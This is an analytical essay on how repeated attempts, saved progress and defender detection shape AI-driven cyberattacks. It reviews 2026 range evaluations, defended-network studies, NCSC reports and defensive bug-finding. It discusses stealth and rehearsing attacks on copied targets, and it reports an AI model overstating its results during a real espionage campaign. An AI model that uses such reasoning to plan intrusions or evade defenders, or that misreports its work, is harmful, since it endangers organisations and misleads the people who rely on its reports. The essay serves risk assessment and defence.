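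Sometimes the attacker gets only a limited number of tries, k, at each step. All k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of getting through every step is

[1 − (1 − p)^k]^n.

In a ten-step attack where each try at a step independently has a 50% chance of success, an attacker who gets five tries per step has a 31/32 chance of completing any given step and a (31/32)^10, or 73%, chance of completing all ten. If the attacker instead had five attempts at the whole attack, each starting from the first step and ending at the first failure, the chance of completing it at least once would be 0.5%.

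| Chance of success per try | One run completes all ten steps | Average tries, restarting | Average tries, keeping progress | Success with up to five tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001% | 12.2 million | 50 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,046 | 20 | 73% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 42 | 12.5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 19 | 11.1 | over 99.9% |

Saving progress helps most when the system is unreliable. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, starting over after every failure takes less than twice as many tries as continuing from the last successful step.

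Attack length also matters much less to an attacker who can keep the progress from completed steps. If each attempt at a step has a 50% chance of success, allowing up to eight tries per step gives a 96% chance of completing a ten-step attack, and allowing up to eleven gives a 95% chance of completing a hundred-step attack. An attacker who had to restart after every failure would need more than 10^30 runs on average to complete the hundred steps.

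Even one save point, after the fifth of ten steps, cuts the average number of tries from 2,046 to 124, because the attacker in effect faces two five-step attacks that take 62 tries each on average. The attacker can also do better than the 73% figure, which assumes giving up after five failures at any one step, even if the other steps went quickly. An attacker with 30 tries in total, to use on whichever step comes next, would finish 98% of the time.

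### What has to be in place

Recombination, or joining successes from different attempts, requires progress that the attacker can save. This is easy when the attacker can copy the target after each success and return to the copy. On a live network, only some progress lasts, such as possession of a stolen document. The attacker must also be able to check each step separately to know which results to keep, and a person or program has to record what worked and pass it to the next attempt.

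In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND researchers gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the hacking exercises from an earlier study with human participants. Those participants had generally struggled, even with help from 2025 chatbots, and had almost never solved the harder exercises. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. One model saved time and money by building on the progress a different model had made on the same target, although nobody had arranged a handover. Sperisen and colleagues warn that partly repaired systems could give real attackers the same advantage. If testers forget to reset a target, the second model will also look better than it is.

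*AgentCyberRange*, by Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), gives some idea of how much a head start helps. They tested six AI systems on breaking into web applications and, separately, on spreading through a company-like network from a starting point inside it. The best system, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, completed 16.1% of the web tasks and 31.7% of the network tasks. More detailed hints about the weaknesses raised these rates to 33.0% and 46.3%. An attacker's earlier attempts could supply some of the same information. Multiplying 16.1% by 31.7% would not give the chance of a complete attack, though, because an intruder may need to exploit only one of an application's many flaws to get inside.

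A program that passes results along also has to decide what to do next. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handled individual tasks well but failed when they had to put the tasks in order, choose between branches or repair their own errors. A later Irregular publication, *Introducing SOLVE+*, says models can now chain tasks into full operations, and mentions a group of agents that kept up an intrusion for several days. A person running an attack may therefore be able to leave more of the coordination to the model.

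### Where the chain breaks

A multi-step attack fails if any required step never succeeds, and a step that rarely succeeds takes most of the tries. Suppose nine steps each have a 90% chance of success per try and the tenth has a 1% chance. An attacker who keeps their progress after a failure needs 110 tries on average, 100 of them on the hard step. If every failure sends the attacker back to the first step, the average is about 274 tries when the hard step comes first and about 1,680 when it comes last, because each failure at the hard step then discards nine completed steps.

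The more steps an attack has, the more likely it is to contain one that is impossible for the system. If each of 32 steps has an independent 2% chance of being impossible, 48% of such attacks contain at least one impossible step and will fail however many times the system tries. This calculation assumes a single route. A real network may have another route that avoids the impossible step, and an attacker can also ask an expert or a stronger model for help with that step.

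Saved progress can also disappear when login sessions expire, people change their passwords, or machines restart. Suppose an attacker with ten steps at 50% loses everything when a session ends. If each session lasts for 20 tries, the chance of finishing within one is 59%. If it lasts for 12, the chance falls to 1.9%, and the attacker needs about 52 sessions on average. That is still far better than the 1,024 runs needed on average without saved progress, but shortening the session from 20 tries to 12 removes most of the benefit.

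An attacker who saves progress may also save mistakes. An early error, such as an incomplete map of the network, may not become apparent until several steps later, when it is hard to trace. In the earlier example of ten steps with a 50% success rate each, suppose a check passes every right result and 5% of wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted steps are right, but the chance that all ten are right is only 61%. If the attacker discovers the problem only at the end and then starts from scratch, the attack takes about 31 tries on average, compared with 20 for a perfect check. With a check that passes half of the wrong results, it takes about 770. Retrying step by step can therefore still work well when the check occasionally passes a wrong result, but it loses most of its value when the check is poor.

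### Stalls in two simulated networks

AISI tests whether AI agents can plan and carry out long attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

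Counting only completed attacks would give Opus 4.6 a score of zero, although it typically got halfway. Mythos Preview completed roughly 220 steps in ten runs. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps each. An attacker who could resume one of the failed runs would have about 14 steps left, though resuming would not help if the run had stopped at a step the model could not do.

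If all 32 steps were equally hard, completing three runs in ten would imply a 96.3% chance of getting past each step, and failed runs would stop after about 12 steps on average. They stopped later, so either the later steps are harder or some runs reached the 100-million-token limit before they could finish. AISI expected a larger token budget to help. An agent keeps its progress within a run and can retry a failed step, so the 96.3% isn't the success rate of a single try, and the score already includes some recombination of partial successes.

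In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. If we again assume that all steps are equally difficult, raising the success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4% doubles the completion rate from 30% to 60%. Small improvements in reliability at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump in ability when testers count only complete attacks.

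The second range, Cooling Tower, centres on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, while the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 runs. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so its failure is little evidence about whether it could have attacked the industrial part. To test later steps, testers have to start some runs beyond the obstacle.

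AISI saw another stall with GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of The Last Ones and then stopped making progress. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. If one step is too hard, an attacker may only need to help with that step, whereas a model that loses track of a long plan might do better if a person or another program gave it one short piece at a time.

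Buying more runs helps an attacker little if they all stop at the same step. A full 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. But DeepSeek got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which itself fell well short of the best models.

### When the whole run succeeds

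The strongest models at the end of 2026 may not need saved progress on networks like these. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder range with stronger security and no planted attack route. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
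|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | none |
| | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

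GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range, so its true success rate there is above about 78%, with 95% confidence. At rates that high, an attacker gains little from retrying, best-of-k and all-of-k scores start to converge, and the cost per success is close to the cost of a single run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

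The models got some help with the early part of the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a set-up error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an intruder already had a foothold, though they still had no login details. In the next version, AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately, which should show how much of the attack the error let the models skip.

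AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and with no security team responding, so the results don't show how often the public versions would succeed against a defended company. Thesis9 reports AISI's view that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

### Partial successes in 400 runs

Most range results come from about ten runs per model, too few to show how often a system only partly succeeds. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times against the same deliberately weak server. The server had three services, each with a well-known weakness, and a model could break into any number of them in a single run.

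| Model | No services | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 0 | 7 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31 | 6 | 2 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 6 | 38 | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 21 | 18 | 36 | 25 |

The ranking depends on how many services the attacker needs to break into. GPT-4o-mini broke into at least one service every time, so it is the best choice for an attacker who needs access to any one of them, but it ranks third for an attacker who needs all three.

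Combining Qwen's many partial successes could raise an attacker's chance of success. Its runs broke into the three services 44%, 42% and 79% of the time. In five independent runs, the chance that at least one would break into all three services is 76%. The chance that the five runs together would cover all three is at least 88%, regardless of how successes on different services are correlated within a run. The extra 12 points or more come from runs that a test of complete attacks would count as failures. The services did not depend on one another, so combining results would be easier here than in an attack where each step depends on the last.

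In 52 runs, Qwen declared the attack finished before it had broken into every service. A simple program that checked each service could have prompted it to continue, so some of these failures were due as much to the set-up as to the model. GPT-4o-mini reached the limit of 25 commands or other turns in 23 runs, and might have done better with a higher limit.

The study has serious flaws as a comparison of models. Claude's 61% success rate is largely due to an outage at Anthropic, which cut short 39 of its runs. The other 61 all broke into all three services. An earlier draft of the paper counted the outage errors as refusals. Claude also ran at a temperature of 1.0 because the software omitted the setting, while the other models ran at 0.3. The software gave Qwen the full record of its run but the others only about the last five exchanges.

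This difference in memory could affect whether a model builds on earlier progress. Qwen tried a login found in one service on another in 57 runs, while Claude and Gemini never did. But memory may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini did this in 49 runs with the same short record as Claude and Gemini.

The control software also set the stages the models worked through, interrupted them when they repeated themselves and moved them on when they stayed too long at one stage. An attacker could use similar software, but the scores don't show what the models would do without it. A scanning tool kept its results between runs, so 398 of the 400 runs began with some of the work already done, although Erdem estimates that this saved no more than 30 seconds each time. The pattern of partial success is more useful than the percentages, which have little bearing on what current systems could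 do to a well-protected network because the models were small or old and the weaknesses were easy.

### People between the steps

In one real case, people checked an AI's results and passed them on. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in September 2025 and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The AI did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. People stepped in at key points, such as deciding whether to move to the next stage.

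If that estimate reflects working time, and the human work per target stays the same, a team could handle five to ten times as many targets as it could by hand. To handle more, it would also have to automate the remaining decisions, because they limit the number of targets even if the AI never fails at its part.

Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated its results, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work. In an attack built from saved steps, one false claim can misdirect every later step, so the attackers had to check what the AI told them. This need for human checking makes the campaign weaker evidence for fully automated attacks than the 80 to 90% figure might suggest. The account also comes from the company that made the model and is based on what the company could see.

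The checking may have become easier since then. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that false claims by AI are becoming less of a problem in security work, citing reports of software flaws. In 2025, AI-written reports of invented flaws swamped the programmes that pay people to find real ones. By 2026, according to the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, more reports contained confirmed flaws than before AI, even though many people still used AI to write them. This is indirect evidence about intrusions, since people may have checked the reports before sending them.

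Attackers can also divide the work between models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a compromise of Mexican government bodies and water utilities, discovered in February 2026, in which the attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. A success rate for either model alone would not describe such an attack. Suppose one model completes the first step 90% of the time and the second 1% of the time, another model has those rates reversed, and each step can be retried until it succeeds. Either model alone would need about 101 tries on average to complete both steps, while an attacker who can pass results between the models, using each for its stronger step, would need just over two.

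## When failed attempts are noticed

An attacker with the resources for a hundred attempts may make only four before a defender notices and shuts the attack down. The best-of-100 rate is then a poor measure of the danger. The danger depends on the effective number of attempts, meaning how many the attacker can make before someone stops them. That number depends on what a failure does to the target and on whether anyone is watching.

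### Targets that remember

Guessing a password can be easy or nearly hopeless, depending on where the guessing happens. An intruder who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can test guesses against it on a private machine. The file is non-stateful, meaning that a wrong guess does not change it or alert anyone. The company's login page is stateful because it counts wrong guesses and locks the account after a few.

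Wei and colleagues permit only one attempt per stateful target, which keeps their model simple but is stricter than most real systems. Login pages allow a few mistakes, and a company that receives thousands of security alerts a day will miss some of them. Most live targets therefore allow more than one attempt, but not an unlimited number.

Tests can hide the difference between stateful and non-stateful targets, because testers reset a simulated network after every run. A failed attempt then has no effect on the next one, even if the network is modelled on a stateful target. A model that finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs started each run on a fresh copy of the network. An intruder at a real company has to attack the same network again, and the company's staff may still be on alert from the first failure when the second attempt begins.

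### How many attempts an attacker gets

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, because the defender blocks the attacker or repairs the weakness. An attempt can go three ways:

- It succeeds, with probability p.
- It fails and ends the campaign, with probability (1 − p)d.
- It fails without consequences, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back at the start.

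If S is the attacker's chance of succeeding before the defender ends the campaign, then

S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

and solving for S gives the formula used earlier for account bans:

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and each failure is noticed with probability d, any given attempt is the attacker's last with probability p + (1 − p)d. The attacker therefore makes 1/(p + (1 − p)d) attempts on average. With p = 5% and d = 20%, each attempt has a 24% chance of being the last, so the attacker makes about 4.2 attempts on average and succeeds 21% of the time. If failures were never noticed, a hundred attempts would give a 99.4% chance of at least one success.

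A bigger budget hardly helps this attacker. The chance of success is 19.5% with enough money for ten attempts and 20.8% with unlimited money.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign (d) | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 5% | Success if p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 84% | 99% |
| 5% | 17% | 51% | 95% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 21% | 83% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 9.5% | 67% |
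| 100% | 1% | 5% | 50% |

Catching failures works best against unreliable systems, so defenders can rely on it less as models become more reliable. Raising d from 1% to 20% cuts the attacker's chance of success from 50% to under 5% when p is 1%, but only from 99% to 83% when p is 50%. The attacker always gets at least one attempt, so S never falls below p, even if the defender catches every failure.

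It is easy to overestimate d, because a defender can notice an attack without stopping it. If a defender notices 80% of failed attempts but acts in time on only a quarter of those, d is 20%.

The formula also treats p and d as constant, but they usually change between attempts. For example, a login page that locks after five wrong guesses carries no risk for the first four, and the fifth always ends the attempt. With p = 5%, five tries give a 23% chance of success, so the simpler formula is close in this case. A defender who has already seen three odd alerts will probably take the fourth more seriously, which raises d. An attacker who learns from failures raises p. Which effect is larger depends on the case and can't be determined from the formula.

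### One victim or any victim

An attacker who fails against one organisation can move on to another. If the attacker has a 21% chance of breaching each of ten separate targets, the chance that all ten hold out is 0.79^10, or just under 10%, so the attacker has about a 90% chance of at least one breach. With twenty targets, that chance rises to 99%, even though each target still has a 79% chance of holding out.

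A system that rarely succeeds can still be likely to breach at least one target if it attacks many. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (p) and each failure has a 20% chance of being noticed (d), the system has only a 2.5% chance of breaching any one target before being noticed, but a 92% chance of breaching at least one of 100 targets.

A group that wants the files of one particular ministry has a 21% chance, and breaking into nine other organisations doesn't help unless one of them offers a way into the ministry. Irregular distinguished between skilled groups like this, with one target in mind, and criminals who will take any victim. With the same system and the same defences, the criminals have a 90% chance.

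The 90% figure assumes that the ten outcomes are independent. If all ten organisations run the same software with the same settings, an attack may work on all of them or none. The chance of at least one breach could then be as low as 21%, although a successful attack would do ten times as much damage.

Defenders can also link the targets by warning each other. Suppose the attacker tries the ten targets in turn, and each time a defender stops the attack, there is a 50% chance that its warning protects all the remaining targets. The chance of at least one breach falls from 90% to 34%. If the first defender to stop the attack always protects the rest, it falls to 21%, the same as for a single target. But warnings take time to write, send and act on, so an attacker who tries all ten targets on the same afternoon still has most of the original 90% chance of at least one breach.

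### Practising out of sight

Attackers can sometimes arrange to fail where the defender cannot see them. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a target, builds a duplicate, improves the agent on the duplicate, and then makes only one attempt on the real target. Practicing on the duplicate turns part of a stateful problem into a non-stateful one.

Suppose only one plan in 20 works. An attacker who tries plans on the live target has a 21% chance of success if d is 20%. An attacker with a copy of the target can test plans on it until one works, which takes 20 attempts on average, and then use that plan on the real target. If plans that work on the copy also work on the real target 80% of the time, the first live attempt has an 80% chance of success, and the defender has had no earlier failures to notice. If the copy is bad and such plans work on the real target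 only 10% of the time, the first live attempt has a 10% chance of success, compared with 5% without rehearsal.

The value of rehearsing depends on how closely the copy matches the real system. Anyone can obtain widely used software and run it privately, but an outsider will find it much harder to copy a company's passwords, its unusual settings or the way its staff respond to an alarm. The attacker also has to pay for the 20 attempts on the copy.

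Best-of-k scores from simulated networks that reset after each run can reasonably be read as the chance that an attacker finds a working plan in rehearsal. To measure the chance that the plan then works on a live target, testers need a separate test with somebody defending.

### Tests with a defender present

Few tests include a defender, and the results of the best-known ones differ on how much a defender helps. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to attack several simulated networks, first undefended and then with an AI defender on the same network. The attacker knew only where to start, while the defender had maps of the network and administrators' passwords. On the two most realistic networks, which represent a technology company and a pair of linked organisations, the defender also had a 30-minute head start.

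The researchers tested two models as the defender: Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini, a smaller model that organisations can run on their own computers. On the two simpler networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the attacker had an hour to find hidden flags. On the two realistic networks, the researchers counted the machines the attacker took over completely. In this table, the results for the simpler networks come from a single defender that controlled every machine.

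| Network | No defender | Opus 4.6 defending | alias2-mini defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 0 flags | 0 flags |
| Technology company | 11 of 13 machines in 4 hours (better of two sessions) | 6 of 13 in 12 hours | 11 of 13 in under 5 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions | 0 machines in 7 hours | 0 machines in under 5 hours |

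The zeros need careful interpretation. On the 30-machine network, the defenders won by setting firewalls to block traffic, which made every server unreachable. The score counted only captured flags, so defenders lost no points for also cutting off ordinary users, which a real company could not do for long.

Defender placement also mattered a lot. With a defender on only one of the 30 machines, the attacker still captured 18 to 21 flags, about as many as with no defender. The paper credits some of these defenders with protecting a third of the flags, but the attacker missed the same number when there was no defender.

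On the technology company's network, the attacker still took control. Opus 4.6, as defender, changed the staff passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system, and the attacker got in through that system. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit the defender with tripling the time needed and reducing the number of captured machines from 11, in one undefended session, to 6. The longer time may well be real. The drop in machines is less convincing, because the other undefended session also ended with six, after some workstations crashed. When alias2-mini defended the same network, it noticed the attacker in about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it locked itself out of its own machine in the fourth hour and made no difference to the result.

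The comparison for the two linked organisations is uneven too. Without a defender, the attacker needed several sessions to take all 16 machines, and captured only three in one session of just over four hours. A defended session of seven hours can't show that the attacker would have failed over 48 hours. Opus 4.6 detected the attack after 32 minutes and contained it within another 16. But alias2-mini also lost no machines, even though it put its firewall rules on the wrong computer. The network's existing strong passwords and limits on login attempts provided most of the protection.

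The researchers ran one session for each defender on each of the two realistic networks. One failure in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%, so these results are closer to case studies than to measurements. Most of the authors work for Alias Robotics, a security company, and the rest work for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the two networks and sells such exercises. Their account is more believable because they report failures in their own defenders.

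In *ZERO-APT*, Zheng and Zhu (2026) ran many more trials in a simpler setting. Their attacker starts with access to a Windows server and must achieve a goal such as stealing login details or reaching a second machine. Each round, the attacker acts, a defender looks for signs of the attack in the system's logs, and a judge decides whether the defender's evidence is good enough. All three are AI models. Zheng and Zhu compared their own attacking system with three others against three levels of defence, with 20 runs of each of five scenarios at every level.

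| Attacking system | Weak defence | Medium defence | Strong defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT (a person carries out the model's suggestions) | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora (plans the whole attack in advance) | 84% | 20% | 0% |

The weak defender has no detection rules and must find the attack among records of ordinary activity. The medium defender has clean logs and four rules that flag suspicious events. The strong defender also knows the attacker's usual techniques. The first two systems do equally well against the weak defender and differ only against a better one. Aurora does well until a defender responds, then does much worse because it never changes its plan. A test without a defender would have ranked it above PentestGPT.

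The 52% is not an estimate of S, because d, the chance that a failure ends the campaign, is close to zero in this test. When the defender catches an action, the judge usually cancels that round's results and forbids the action, but the attacker loses only one of its 8 to 12 rounds and can continue. If a defender caught half of all actions and every catch ended the attack, an attacker who needed four rounds would succeed only one time in 16. One scenario, a secret theft of data in four stages, treated detection as compromising the mission. ZERO-APT succeeded there in 11 of 20 runs against the strong defender, a surprisingly high share, though the sample is small.

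Two other features of the design make the percentages hard to apply to real attacks. The judge helps ZERO-APT by telling it what gave it away, which real defenders don't do. The medium and strong defenders have an easier job than real ones because their logs are free of the ordinary activity found at any working company. The fall from 94% to 52% is good evidence that detection matters even when the attacker may continue, but neither number can be taken as the success rate against a real security team.

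In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) asked whether a successful attack would also have stayed hidden. They gave eight models 14 tasks based on mistakes they had seen AI agents make in authorised security work. Every task had a discreet solution and a careless one, and the instructions did not mention discretion. Three AI models read the full record of each run and voted on whether the agent had exposed itself.

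Across 771 runs, the agents solved 68.4% of the tasks but only 43.8% cleanly. More than a third of their successes would have left them exposed. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of clean successes, 53.8%, and solved about 81% in all. GLM 5.2 solved more, about 87%, but only 50.4% cleanly.

More attempts would not close most of this gap. Opus 4.8 succeeded cleanly in every run of five tasks and in no run of seven others, so its results varied on only two. No model succeeded cleanly on four of the 14 tasks, although the agents reached the goal in 70% of runs on one of those four. A best-of-k score that counts only clean successes would therefore level off quickly as k increases. An attacker who told the agent to be careful might do better, so this limit applies to the models as Dawson and Wood instructed them.

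The benchmark had no live defender, and the judges counted a broad range of actions as exposure, including changing real users' accounts or deleting data, which a busy company might not notice for weeks. The three judging models agreed on 90% to 94% of runs, but all three were also among the eight models tested, and no human experts checked the verdicts. The results show that agents often leave traces, but not how often anyone would find them in time.

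AISI's cyber ranges measure long attacks well, but not how defenders respond to them. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say in April 2026 whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI planned to build ranges with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time response.

Zero Energy, the range that AISI reported on in December, was better secured, but Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so a defender could not have relied on failed runs as a warning and would have had to detect and interrupt a run that was otherwise going to succeed. If each step of a 32-step attack had an independent 5% chance of triggering a response that ended the attack, a model that never made a mistake would still finish only 19% of the time.

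Defenders would at least have had time to respond. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, while the Opus 4.6 defender in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* noticed its attacker within about two hours on both of the realistic networks. On one of those networks, the attacker still won ten hours later. Until AISI publishes results from a range with a working response team, the success rates are best read as the chance of a break-in at an organisation where nobody is watching for attacks. With little extra work, testers could report how many alerts each run would have triggered, which would let readers apply their own estimate of d.

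### The attacks of autumn 2026

Many organisations fit that description, and some evidence of what happens when attackers can try them all emerged in autumn 2026. It comes mostly from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on computer security. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems without the latest security fixes.

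In September, Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the agency, argued that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers, so AI-enabled attacks would probably grow. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were by then issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being found.

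Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. That timing doesn't fit perfectly with the earlier statements, possibly because victims can take weeks to discover and report a break-in. The earlier statements also compared attacks with the large number of newly discovered flaws, whereas the later one covered any attack that used AI.

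The attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI models run hacking tools over many steps. Developers had built them for authorised security testing. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that one such framework was reportedly behind a compromise of the European Commission in October, and that the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. State-sponsored groups as well as criminals can therefore make repeated attempts with little effort.

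*UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the NCSC as describing automated attempts against organisations' internet-facing systems "in quick succession". Some of these attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold for further work by an agent or a person. When attacks follow each other this quickly, there is little time for one victim's warning to reach the next.

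The agency was clear that the attacks were not novel, since they exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker already had. The frameworks did make attacks more persistent. Compared with people working without them, they were faster, searched exhaustively, adapted to failures immediately and cost little to run. In terms of the formula, attackers gained more attempts and targets, and p may have risen slowly as each failure informed the next attempt.

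The NCSC also found the attacks noisy, which made them easy to detect. Detection does little to hinder an attacker who will accept any victim. Suppose a framework works once in 100 attempts, and 90% of its failures lead the defender to shut it out. An attacker who keeps trying until it succeeds or is shut out has about a 1.1% chance of breaching any one organisation. Across 1,000 organisations, the attacker can expect about 11 breaches from an average of little more than one attempt at each.

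Improving detection further would help very little in that situation. Even if every failure led to a block, the expected number of breaches would fall only from 11 to 10. Reducing p from 1% to 0.1%, by fixing known flaws and removing forgotten passwords, would cut that number to about one. This supports the NCSC's advice that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

Martin's account of the NCSC's findings gives no count of attacks and no success rate, so nobody can use it to estimate p or d. The agency learns mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, and noisy ones are bound to be common among those. The findings might omit a quieter group working on one valuable target.

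The attacks also do not show what the strongest models could do, because the frameworks ran mainly on cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. After AISI published the Zero Energy results, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* followed, and Constantin reports that it told organisations they must reassess their resilience now.

The NCSC warned that the noise may not last if developers of future frameworks prioritise stealth. In the example of 1,000 organisations, if 10% of failures led to a block instead of 90%, the attacker could expect about 92 breaches rather than 11, even with the same success rate per attempt.

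## Which defensive uses can rely on repeated attempts

Defenders can retry too. A company that searches its own software for flaws can run a model a thousand times, keep the one run that finds something and throw away the rest. So the claim that retries favour attackers holds for some tasks and fails for others. Three questions help to sort them:

- Can the defender check whether an attempt succeeded?
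- Is a failed attempt harmless?
- Is one success enough?

If all three answers are yes, the best-of-k rate is a fair measure of what a system can do for a defender, but even one no can make it badly misleading.

| Defensive task | Can the defender check a success? | Is a failure harmless? | Is one success enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching one's own code for flaws | Often, by running a test case | Yes | Yes, each flaw is worth fixing |
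| Attacking a copy of one's own network | Yes | Yes | Yes, each way in is worth closing |
| Proving that a program has a security property | Yes, with a proof checker | Yes | Yes |
| Spotting intruders on a live network | Only by investigating | No | No |
| Blocking suspicious activity automatically | Only by investigating | No | No |
| Installing patches on running systems | Partly, by testing on a copy first | No | No |

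### Attacking a copy of one's own network

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for configuration mistakes in its own research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The staff used a staging version, a separate copy with the same defences as the live platform but no real data, so a failed attempt could not hurt anyone. They assumed the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access.

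They used several frontier models in three ways. A coding agent read the source code and reported what looked wrong. An autonomous agent worked inside the staging copy and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. A security researcher directed a model step by step, approving each action. The second and third methods both found a previously unknown flaw that let an ordinary user reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five steps. One model found the whole route for under £150, and the project used less than £1,000 of tokens in all.

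Reading the code produced the most reports labelled high or critical, but also the most noise. An experienced engineer found that many of the reported problems were less serious than labelled or impossible to exploit, and some were deliberate design choices. This method took the least effort to start but used the most staff time, probably because it had no verifier. An agent that opens another user's files has shown that the flaw exists, but when a model has only read the code, someone has to check whether the flaw it reports is real. AISI gives no count of false reports, and its £1,000 figure excludes two weeks of engineers' time, which probably cost much more than the tokens.

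### Thousands of bug reports

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran into the same problem earlier. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that the company had asked older models such as GPT-4 to read risky code, but false reports made the method impractical. Mozilla's newer system has the model write and run a test case, and discards suspected bugs that the model can't reproduce. With Mythos Preview, this system found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. In April 2026 Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

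Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, but an attacker couldn't necessarily use each one to take over the browser. Mozilla bases the rating on the type of crash and usually doesn't check whether an attacker could exploit the bug. Firefox also has several layers of protection, so an attacker generally needs to combine several bugs.

A crash is a good but imperfect check. *FalseCrashReducer* (2025) is about fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of inputs and watches for crashes. Fuzzing needs small test programs, and when an AI system writes them, they often crash in ways the real software never would. These false reports make maintainers less willing to trust later ones.

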